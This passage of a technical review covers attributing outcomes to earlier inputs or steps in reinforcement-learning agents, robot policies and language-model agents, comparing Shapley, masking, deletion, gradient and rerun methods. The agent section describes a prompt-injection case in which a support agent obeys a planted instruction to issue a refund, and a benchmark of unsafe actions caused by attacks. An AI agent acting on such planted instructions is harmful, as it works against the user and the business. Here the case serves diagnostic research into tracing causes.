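Two features require four returns, and $n$ features require $2^n$. Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board has 16 features, so each state has 65,536 combinations. Beechey and colleagues describe this board as close to the limit for exact calculation.

Beechey and Şimşek developed FastSVERL to predict the scores instead of calculating each one from scratch. For outcomes, they train one network to predict how the policy would act with any set of features hidden. A value network then uses those action probabilities to learn the expected return for each state and set of visible features. Finally, a network learns the scores $\hat\phi_i$ by minimising

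$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v(C) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The exact Shapley values minimise this error if the sets $C$ have the right weights and the scores must add up to the total change in return. The trained network's scores may not add up to this total, so Beechey and Şimşek divide any remaining difference equally among the features.

They checked the outcome scores on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough to calculate exact answers. Every network's mean squared error was below 0.01. An error of 0.01 would mean each score was typically off by 0.1, which is noticeable when a wrong guess loses 1 point. Networks that learned from other networks' predictions were less accurate than those that learned from exact values, so errors passed from one stage to the next.

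Larger versions of Mastermind had 24 to 36 features, and the largest had at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states. Training took 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the network that handles hidden features and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the one that predicts scores, with no clear increase as the game grew. But these experiments covered only behaviour scores and had no exact scores to compare them with. Beechey and Şimşek didn't record how much computing the experiments used.

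They also halved the training for behaviour scores. They sampled one state that matched the visible features and used the policy's action probability in that state, instead of training a network to handle hidden features. The resulting scores were as accurate as those learned from exact values.

The evidence for outcome scores therefore comes from a game with only two guesses, and we can infer little from it about rewards that arrive hundreds of steps later. FastSVERL also predicts the result of the rerun instead of performing it. Once trained, it is much faster, but errors in the value network can carry over into its scores.

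### Masks that preserve the reward

Images have too many pixels for exact Shapley values. Some researchers instead train a network to hide as much of each frame as possible while keeping something about the agent the same. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, multiply each frame by a mask with values between 0 and 1. If $\tilde s_t$ is the masked version of state $s_t$, their network minimises

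$$\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( D\big[\pi(\tilde s_t), \pi(s_t)\big] + \alpha\,\big|\hat V(\tilde s_t) - \hat V(s_t)\big| \Big)$$

plus a penalty for leaving pixels visible. Here $D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities, and $\alpha$ is a small weight.

The formula preserves actions and value estimates, not rewards, although Shi and colleagues present this as an explanation of long-term behaviour. The states also come from recorded episodes. If masking changes an action during training, the next state stays the same, so the loss can't account for how the new action would have affected later states.

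When they reran the games afterwards, agents that saw only the masked frames lost no return, but neither did agents given masks from two simpler training objectives. In another experiment, they hid parts of the four most recent frames, which the agent receives together. Hiding parts of any one of the three earlier frames made little difference, but hiding parts of the latest three nearly ruined the agent's play. The small effects of hiding parts of single frames therefore poorly predicted the effect of hiding parts of several at once.

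Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a mask should preserve the reward instead of the action. A car that steers left by 0.12 and one that steers left by 0.15 may avoid the same collision and earn the same reward, so a mask that preserves the exact angle may keep irrelevant details. Their method, RL-in-RL, gives the mask network its own reward,

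$$\tilde r_t = -\big(R(s_t, \pi(s_t)) - R(s_t, \pi(\tilde s_t))\big)^2,$$

which is highest when the masked and unmasked frames lead to equally rewarded actions. Because they can't differentiate the environment, they train the network by reinforcement learning, again with a penalty for visible pixels.

The basic, one-step version compares only the next reward. A longer version compares the discounted reward over $K$ steps, but masks the frame only for the first action, so the policy sees full frames for the remaining steps. With $K = 10$ in a driving simulator, the masks highlighted mostly the same road markings as the one-step version, but further ahead.

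Neither version would work well in the corridor with the key. Every action earns 0 until the door is within range, so hiding the whole frame would not change the reward. Yang and colleagues say their method can handle sparse rewards and point to Pong, where only 1.36 per cent of steps have a nonzero reward. But the one-step comparison provides little guidance at the other steps, so the masks that look sensible at those steps probably reflect what the network learned from the few steps with a reward.

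Both groups measured the return of policies that could see only the pixels kept by each method:

| Method for choosing pixels | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask preserving rewards (Yang and colleagues) | 2,802 | 2,561 | 738 |
| Mask preserving single actions | 2,755 | 2,357 | 740 |
| Mask preserving actions and values (Shi and colleagues) | 2,903 | 2,517 | not reported |
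| SARFA | 2,369 | 2,085 | not reported |
| Blur | 1,741 | 1,830 | 563 |
| Gradient | 820 | 836 | 298 |

The blur and gradient results for Enduro and Seaquest are essentially identical in the two papers, so they are probably not independent. With the pixels chosen by gradients, policies earned only 29 to 40 per cent as much reward as with the reward-preserving mask, which suggests that gradients are poor at finding everything needed to play the game. However, the comparison favours the trained masks, because their training ensures that the policy can still act well on what remains.

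Preserving rewards had little advantage over preserving actions in these games. The difference was clearer in the driving simulator, where the agent earns rewards for speed and for staying in the right-hand lane. The action-preserving mask highlighted the yellow centre line and both white lines, whereas the reward-preserving mask mostly highlighted the right white line.

Yang and colleagues then removed each line from the road and let the agent drive, averaging the return over 100 random seeds. The return hardly changed without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right one. Further tests suggested that the yellow line helped to reproduce the agent's exact actions, which may explain why the action-preserving mask kept it. Yang and colleagues call the attention to this line redundant, which is true only for explaining the reward.

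### When a robot needs each of its inputs

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) measures how much each input contributes to success at different stages of a robot's task. The policy studied, OpenVLA-OFT, controls a simulated robot arm using four inputs: a camera facing the scene, a camera on the wrist, readings of the robot's own position, and a written instruction. Each time it receives these inputs, it chooses the next eight actions at once.

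For each task, Kim and Park divide one successful run into phases at the points where the robot's movements change abruptly. They move each boundary to the nearest point where the policy receives new inputs, because they can't change an input halfway through a group of eight actions. Each block is one input in one phase, such as "wrist camera in phase 2". With four inputs and three to six phases, each task has 12 to 24 blocks.

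Withholding a block means replacing the block's input throughout its phase with an average image, an average position reading or an empty instruction. The whole task is then rerun. If an earlier replacement sends the arm somewhere else, the cameras show its new surroundings, so errors can build up or the policy can correct them.

Kim and Park sample 128 random orders of the 20 blocks, because trying every combination would require about a million runs per task. For each order, they start with every input replaced, restore the blocks one at a time, and record whether the robot succeeds after each change. A block's score is the average effect of restoring it on success. If restoring a block turns failure into success in 20 per cent of orders and otherwise changes nothing, its score is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.035. In artificial examples with known answers, 128 orders gave an average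 error below 0.03.

They applied this to 30 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In 25 of them, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. This count is weak evidence on its own, because random scores would also make the top input change often. The patterns within each group of tasks are more informative. In one group, the wrist camera mattered most at first and the position readings mattered more later. In another, the written instruction mattered early, and the wrist camera and position readings mattered more later.

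Kim and Park also repeated the analysis with grey images, blurred images and visual noise as replacements. The rank correlation between any two versions ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, so the order of importance was fairly stable, although the sizes of the scores depended on the replacement.

### Does one-step sensitivity predict task importance?

Kim and Park also used these experiments to test one-step scores directly. They ranked the blocks by how much replacing each one changed the policy's immediate action, then compared this ranking with the one from full reruns. They also replaced one block at a time and measured the fall in success, and scored the blocks of each phase separately with all other phases intact.

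The deletion test replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success. The insertion test kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. The table shows the area under each curve, where higher is better, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| How the blocks were ranked | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley scores from full reruns | 0.104 (0.050–0.163) | 0.810 (0.746–0.861) |
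| Shapley scores within each phase | 0.082 (0.035–0.144) | 0.796 (0.743–0.846) |
| One block replaced at a time | 0.017 (0.002–0.035) | 0.780 (0.697–0.851) |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.030 (0.002–0.062) | 0.670 (0.548–0.777) |
| In random order | 0.005 (0.001–0.009) | 0.278 (0.228–0.325) |

One-step sensitivity predicts task importance, but imperfectly. It closed about three quarters of the gap between a random ranking and the full reruns in the deletion test, but only a quarter in the insertion test. The full reruns were better in both tests, and the confidence intervals for the paired differences excluded zero.

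The tests somewhat favour the full reruns because they use the same replacements and the same measure of success as the scores. They also don't test gradients. Replacing a whole camera image is a large change, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a tiny one and can miss an important input if the policy is saturated. The result may be too optimistic about how well gradients would do, but only an experiment with gradients could show whether it is.

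Replacing one block at a time did nearly as well as the Shapley scores in the deletion test, with no clear difference between them. It did much worse in the insertion test, as expected when inputs can substitute for each other. Someone who only wants to know which inputs would break the task if they failed may not need the Shapley scores, which take more computation.

### Early inputs that change the value of later ones

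A Shapley score doesn't show whether two inputs need each other or can replace each other. If a robot needs both of two blocks to succeed, each block gets a score of 0.5. Each also gets 0.5 if either block is enough by itself, even though removing one block would then do no harm, whereas in the first case it would make the robot fail.

Kim and Park distinguish these cases by measuring the interaction between an earlier block $i$ and a later block $j$:

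$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_C\big[v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C)\big].$$

Here $v$ is the probability of success, and the average is over sets $C$ of other blocks. If only these two blocks matter, the interaction is 1 when the robot needs both and −1 when either is enough. The largest positive interaction was between the wrist camera in an earlier phase and the position readings in a later one.

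Among 1,046 pairs with negative interactions, the later block raised the success rate by 0.025 when the earlier block was present and by 0.082 when it was missing. Kim and Park highlight this 3.3-fold increase, but it follows from how they selected the pairs. A negative interaction means by definition that the later block helps more when the earlier one is missing.

Their follow-up test is better evidence. They took the strongest interactions from each task and remeasured them in new runs. The positive interactions averaged 0.182 and the negative ones −0.066, compared with 0.006 for pairs chosen for their near-zero interaction. Both kinds of interaction therefore seem real, but the negative ones are weaker, and their signs were less consistent for individual pairs.

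Kim and Park looked at negative pairs in which replacing the earlier block had already pushed the arm off course. In 62.5 per cent of them, the later input helped the robot complete the task without returning the arm to its original path. An explanation based only on how closely the robot repeated its original movements would miss this recovery. The action-preserving masks had a similar problem, since they gave weight to a yellow line that the car did not need.

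### Reruns, simulators and unnatural inputs

Kim and Park's method needs $L(N+1)$ runs for $N$ blocks and $L$ orders. With one kind of replacement, that is 1,664 to 3,200 runs per task and 77,568 for all 30 tasks. Using all four kinds takes 310,272 runs, not counting any for interactions, whereas a gradient of the policy needs no reruns.

Thousands of reruns are practical only in a simulator that can return to the same starting state. A real robot can repeat a task, but not with objects in exactly the same places, and some runs would end in collisions. FastSVERL needs fewer new runs because it can learn partly from stored experience, but that experience must cover the states an agent would reach with its inputs hidden.

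Replacement inputs cause a different problem, because a policy that receives an average camera image may fail either because it lacks information or because its training data had no such images. Kim and Park acknowledge that this can affect the size of their scores. The agreement between their four replacements is only partly reassuring, since all four could differ from the training data. SVERL avoids strange inputs by averaging the policy's actions over real states, but this requires estimating which states are compatible with the visible features. That is difficult for camera images because two frames almost never match exactly.

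A replacement can also occur at the wrong point in the robot's movement. Kim and Park keep the phase boundaries from the original run, so if a missing input slows the robot down, phase 3 may begin before the arm has finished its phase 2 movement. Any extra time at the end counts as part of the last phase. Scores for late blocks can therefore include the effects of delays that began earlier.

The results come from one policy and one successful reference run per task. If the robot fails even with all its inputs, hiding some of them will seldom make it succeed, so most scores would be close to 0. Explaining a failed run would instead require finding a change that makes the run succeed.

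## Tracing an action or failure to an earlier step in language-model agents

A language-model agent writes text and calls tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. Its episode is a transcript of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) treats the agent as a policy that chooses each action based on the whole history so far, and splits that history into components. An attribution method then scores each component as a feature.

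In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call caused the harm, but the agent had decided to make it one step earlier because of the message. Everything the agent writes also becomes part of its next input, so an early cause can affect later text.

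### Annotated causes in 1,351 transcripts

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from three sets of agent tests, many of which include attacks. The behaviours it covers are 409 actions that advance the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals of unsafe requests. The longest transcript has 97 components. The cause can come up to 23 components before the behaviour, but the average distance is 2.4 to 3.9, depending on the subset.

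A language model labelled the behaviour in each transcript and the one component that mainly caused it. A program checked that the cause came before the behaviour, and a language-model reviewer checked that the labels fitted the definitions. Chen, Sun and colleagues say that people also reviewed the labels, but their procedure doesn't include removing the supposed cause and rerunning the agent. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore measures how well a method agrees with a reader's judgement.

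They tested two simple methods. Incremental attribution reveals the components $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ one at a time and records how much each one raises the log-probability of the behaviour $y$:

$$s_i^{\text{inc}} = \log p(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}).$$

Leave-one-out attribution starts with the full transcript $\tau$ before the behaviour, deletes one component and records the drop, averaged over the $|y|$ tokens of the behaviour:

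$$s_i^{\text{loo}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y \mid \tau \setminus c_i)\Big].$$

The table shows how often the highest-scoring component was the annotated cause, in per cent.

| Behaviour | Distance of the cause | Transcripts | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances the task | 1 | 117 | 100 | 100 |
| | 2 or more | 292 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe action | 1 | 189 | 41.3 | 85.2 |
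| | 2 or more | 342 | 30.1 | 36.8 |
| Refusal | 1 | 205 | 18.0 | 94.6 |
| | 2 or more | 204 | 12.7 | 44.6 |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because typically only the system message and the user's request came before the action in those transcripts. Over all three behaviours, leave-one-out was right in 92 per cent of cases when the cause was one step back and 30 per cent when it was further away. The incremental method's accuracy was 45 per cent for causes one step back and 32 per cent for those further away, so leave-one-out's overall lead came entirely from causes immediately before the behaviour. A rule that always picked the last component would be right in 38 per cent of all transcripts, compared with 37 per cent for the incremental method.

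However, the comparison doesn't isolate distance, because a transcript with a distant cause also has more components between the cause and the behaviour, and each is another candidate cause.

### Deleting text that later steps have already used

A simplified version of the refund example shows why leave-one-out has trouble with distant causes. Suppose the agent reads the user's request, then the planted message, and then writes itself a note saying that it will issue a refund. These are the probabilities that its next action is the refund:

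| Text the agent can see | Probability of a refund next |
|---|---|
| Request | 0.01 |
| Request and message | 0.20 |
| Request, message and note | 0.95 |
| Request and note | 0.90 |

If the refund is a single token, leave-one-out gives the message a score of $\ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05$ and the note a score of 1.56. The message looks unimportant because the note already contains its effect. If the agent had never received the message, it would probably not have written the note, and the refund would have been very unlikely.

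The incremental method does better in this case, scoring the message 3.00 and the note 1.56. But it measures how likely the refund is to come next rather than eventually. If the agent always wrote a note before issuing a refund, the message might raise the probability of an immediate refund only from 0.01 to 0.02. The message would then score 0.69 and the note 3.86.

Editing the history while holding the world fixed measures a direct effect, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Measuring the total effect requires branching off before the event, so that everything after it can change too. Deleting text tests the narrower question of whether hiding it now would stop the next action, which would be useful for a filter that removes suspicious text just before the agent acts. Even then, the edited history may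 not match the world, since deleting a message about a refund doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already issued.

The benchmark contains further signs of this problem. For some unsafe actions, Chen, Sun and colleagues also labelled an attack chain, which spreads the harmful influence, and an execution chain, which carries out the action. Leave-one-out ranked 64 to 90 per cent of the execution components in its top three, depending on the source, but only 21 to 29 per cent of the attack components.

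Written reasoning has the same redundancy. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or deleting single steps in a fixed chain of reasoning had little effect, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. Having the model regenerate the steps after the edit doesn't fully solve this. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that a deleted idea often reappears later, so it measures how many times the idea must be removed before it stops reappearing.

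Another approach traces the cause one link at a time. *Tokengeist* (2026) attributes the final turn to earlier turns, then attributes each of the agent's own turns to the text before it, and so on. On one set of customer-service conversations, this raised the proportion of true sources found from 18 to 87 per cent. Without the chaining, fewer than 20 per cent of the true sources two links back received any score. Most of the gain came from the chaining, since it also helped a method that only compares the meaning of texts. The result shows a likely route for the information, but does not measure what would have happened without the source.

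### Gradients on agent transcripts

In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested a gradient method on transcripts of tool-using agents. Their benchmark has 1,396 questions about particular actions, such as which policy rule an action followed or where a value in it came from. A language model proposed the answers and people checked them.

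The method gives a small open model the transcript and two options, the agent's real action and an alternative that leaves out whatever the question is about. It computes the gradient of the difference between the two options' logits with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Tokens score higher when their gradients are larger and when their embeddings resemble those of the question. The method then combines the token scores within each segment, with a correction for length. This takes one backward pass, while leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes per question.

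The table shows the average of 1 divided by the rank of the true source, so a method that always ranked the source first would score 1.

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 0.438 | 0.234 | 0.307 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.564 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
| Gradient of the action's log-probability | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Gradient of the gap between the two options | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
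| Gap gradient and similarity to the question | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

The fairest comparison is between leave-one-out and the plain gradient, because neither uses the question. The methods in the last two rows have an advantage because they use it. The gradient did better than leave-one-out with two of the three models. All these scores come from small models that didn't take the action, so they indicate which text is relevant to the action, not what the original agent was sensitive to.

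The full system, which combines the three models, also tended to choose steps later than the true source. In one transcript, an agent found a ZIP code at step 12, used it to change the address on an order at step 17, and used it again for the customer's account at step 18. When asked where the ZIP code in step 18 came from, the system chose step 17 instead of step 12. It chose a later mention in 73.3 per cent of its source errors on questions about where a value came from. This resembles explaining away, in which a later state receives the credit that belongs to an earlier event.

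The true source was typically five steps before the action. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy by distance, so the evidence on distance comes from deletion, chained attribution and reruns. Other gradient methods, such as the integrated gradients in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) and integrated policy gradient, deal with written reasoning, not transcripts of tool use.

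### Rerunning the agent from an earlier step

Shah's method repeatedly goes back to a step, lets the agent choose again and runs the episode to the end. This captures the step's effects on later actions, but the agent also remakes every later decision. Suppose an episode has three steps, and the agent fails only if it makes a mistake at step 2, which happens half the time. After a failure, restarting from step 1 or step 2 succeeds half the time, while restarting from step 3 never does. Step 1 therefore looks as important as step 2, although step 1 has no effect on the outcome.

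Shah therefore selects the last step at which choosing again has a statistically clear effect. In the example, this is step 2. The rule also identified the decisive step in a small artificial model, but Shah has not tested it against known causes in real agents. Its result also depends on the number of reruns, because more reruns could make a tiny effect at a later step statistically clear.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model write several corrected versions of a step and reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success. This is useful for repairs, but a good enough correction at a late step might rescue an episode that went wrong much earlier.

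Reruns are noisy as well. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured the effects of 172 steps in a text-based household game. At each step, he compared the original action with four alternatives, playing the game to the end 16 times after each action, and then repeated the experiment with new random seeds. The two experiments took 27,520 runs in total. Effect sizes correlated fairly well between them, at 0.736, but the rankings of the effects correlated at only 0.330. Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

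Zhang then tried to rescue 30 failed episodes. Switching to the most promising alternative at the step where the agent had been least confident raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. But this was only 3.3 points better than doing the same at a randomly chosen step, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. A change that rescues an episode therefore doesn't show that the method found the right step.

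A rerun also has to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The saved states looked identical to the originals, but the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. This happened because the saved copies left out the position of the random-number generator. Comparing restored copies with each other didn't reveal the error, because they all matched. Saving the generator's position fixed the error.

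### Alternative edits from the same workspace

In *FACT*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use reruns to train agents that edit long videos and are scored only on the finished video. They save the project before an action, try several alternatives from that point, and let the same policy complete each version. The difference between two actions' average final scores is the effect of choosing one over the other, including everything that follows from that choice.

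The method also separates the action's advantage from luck in how the tool ran, whereas RUDDER's shares combine the two. If the agent makes a good cut but the export unexpectedly fails, the cut can keep its positive credit while the failure counts against the tool's execution.

Trying alternatives at every step would take too many resources, so Yan and colleagues train networks to predict the tool's response, the resulting project and its eventual value. They compared these predictions with real reruns on source videos held out of training, using three alternative actions at each point. "Direct" is a simpler network that predicts an action's value without predicting the tool's response. "Direction" is how often a method correctly predicted whether a strong effect was positive or negative.

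| Size of the agent's model | Squared error, FACT | Squared error, direct | Direction, FACT | Direction, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.137 | 0.183 | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| 4 billion | 0.099 | 0.215 | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| 9 billion | 0.090 | 0.109 | 92.3% | 76.9% |

FACT had the lower error every time, but for the two smaller models it predicted the direction only slightly better than chance. The result for the largest model comes from only five source videos, and the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero. Both methods picked the same best action at every point in that test.

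One example compares three actions from the same draft. Recalling relevant segments had an effect of +0.313 (FACT predicted +0.302), analysing the video had an effect of 0 (predicted −0.161), and cutting a batch of clips had an effect of −0.313 (predicted −0.141). FACT identified the best action, but it predicted less than half the harm from cutting and wrongly ranked analysing the video as the worst action.

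Training on these scores made a modest difference. On 337 editing requests, the 9-billion-parameter agent scored 2.21 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for the best competing training method. A small set of videos by human editors averaged 3.20.

### Reporting the outcome of each skill

A better record of the episode can also help an agent find its own mistake. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had language-model agents write programs to control a simulated robot arm. After each round of trials, the agent read a report and revised its program. The reports covered either the whole episode, each movement of the arm, or each skill, such as locating an object or grasping it. The table shows the percentage of successes on new layouts:

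| Report | All tasks | Tool hanging | Syringe packing | Gear meshing | USB-C insertion | Cable routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Whole episode | 25 | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Each movement | 36 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Each skill | 52 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 |

In the tool-hanging task, the robot missed the hook at the end of the episode, so the agent that saw only the final result kept revising the last reaching movement. The mistake was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Reports on each skill included this estimate and exposed the error. Reports on each movement were more detailed in time but left out perception, so they could show only the bad movements that followed.

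Syringe packing had the opposite result, with agents doing best when given a report on the whole episode. In this task, what went wrong is already visible when a syringe lies across the opening of its container. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested each program on only ten new layouts and give no uncertainty intervals for these figures, so small differences between the reports may be due to chance.

Knowing which step failed was also not enough by itself. In a separate comparison, the overall success rate was 19 per cent when reports gave only outcomes and 52 per cent when they also described the relative positions of the objects and their working parts.
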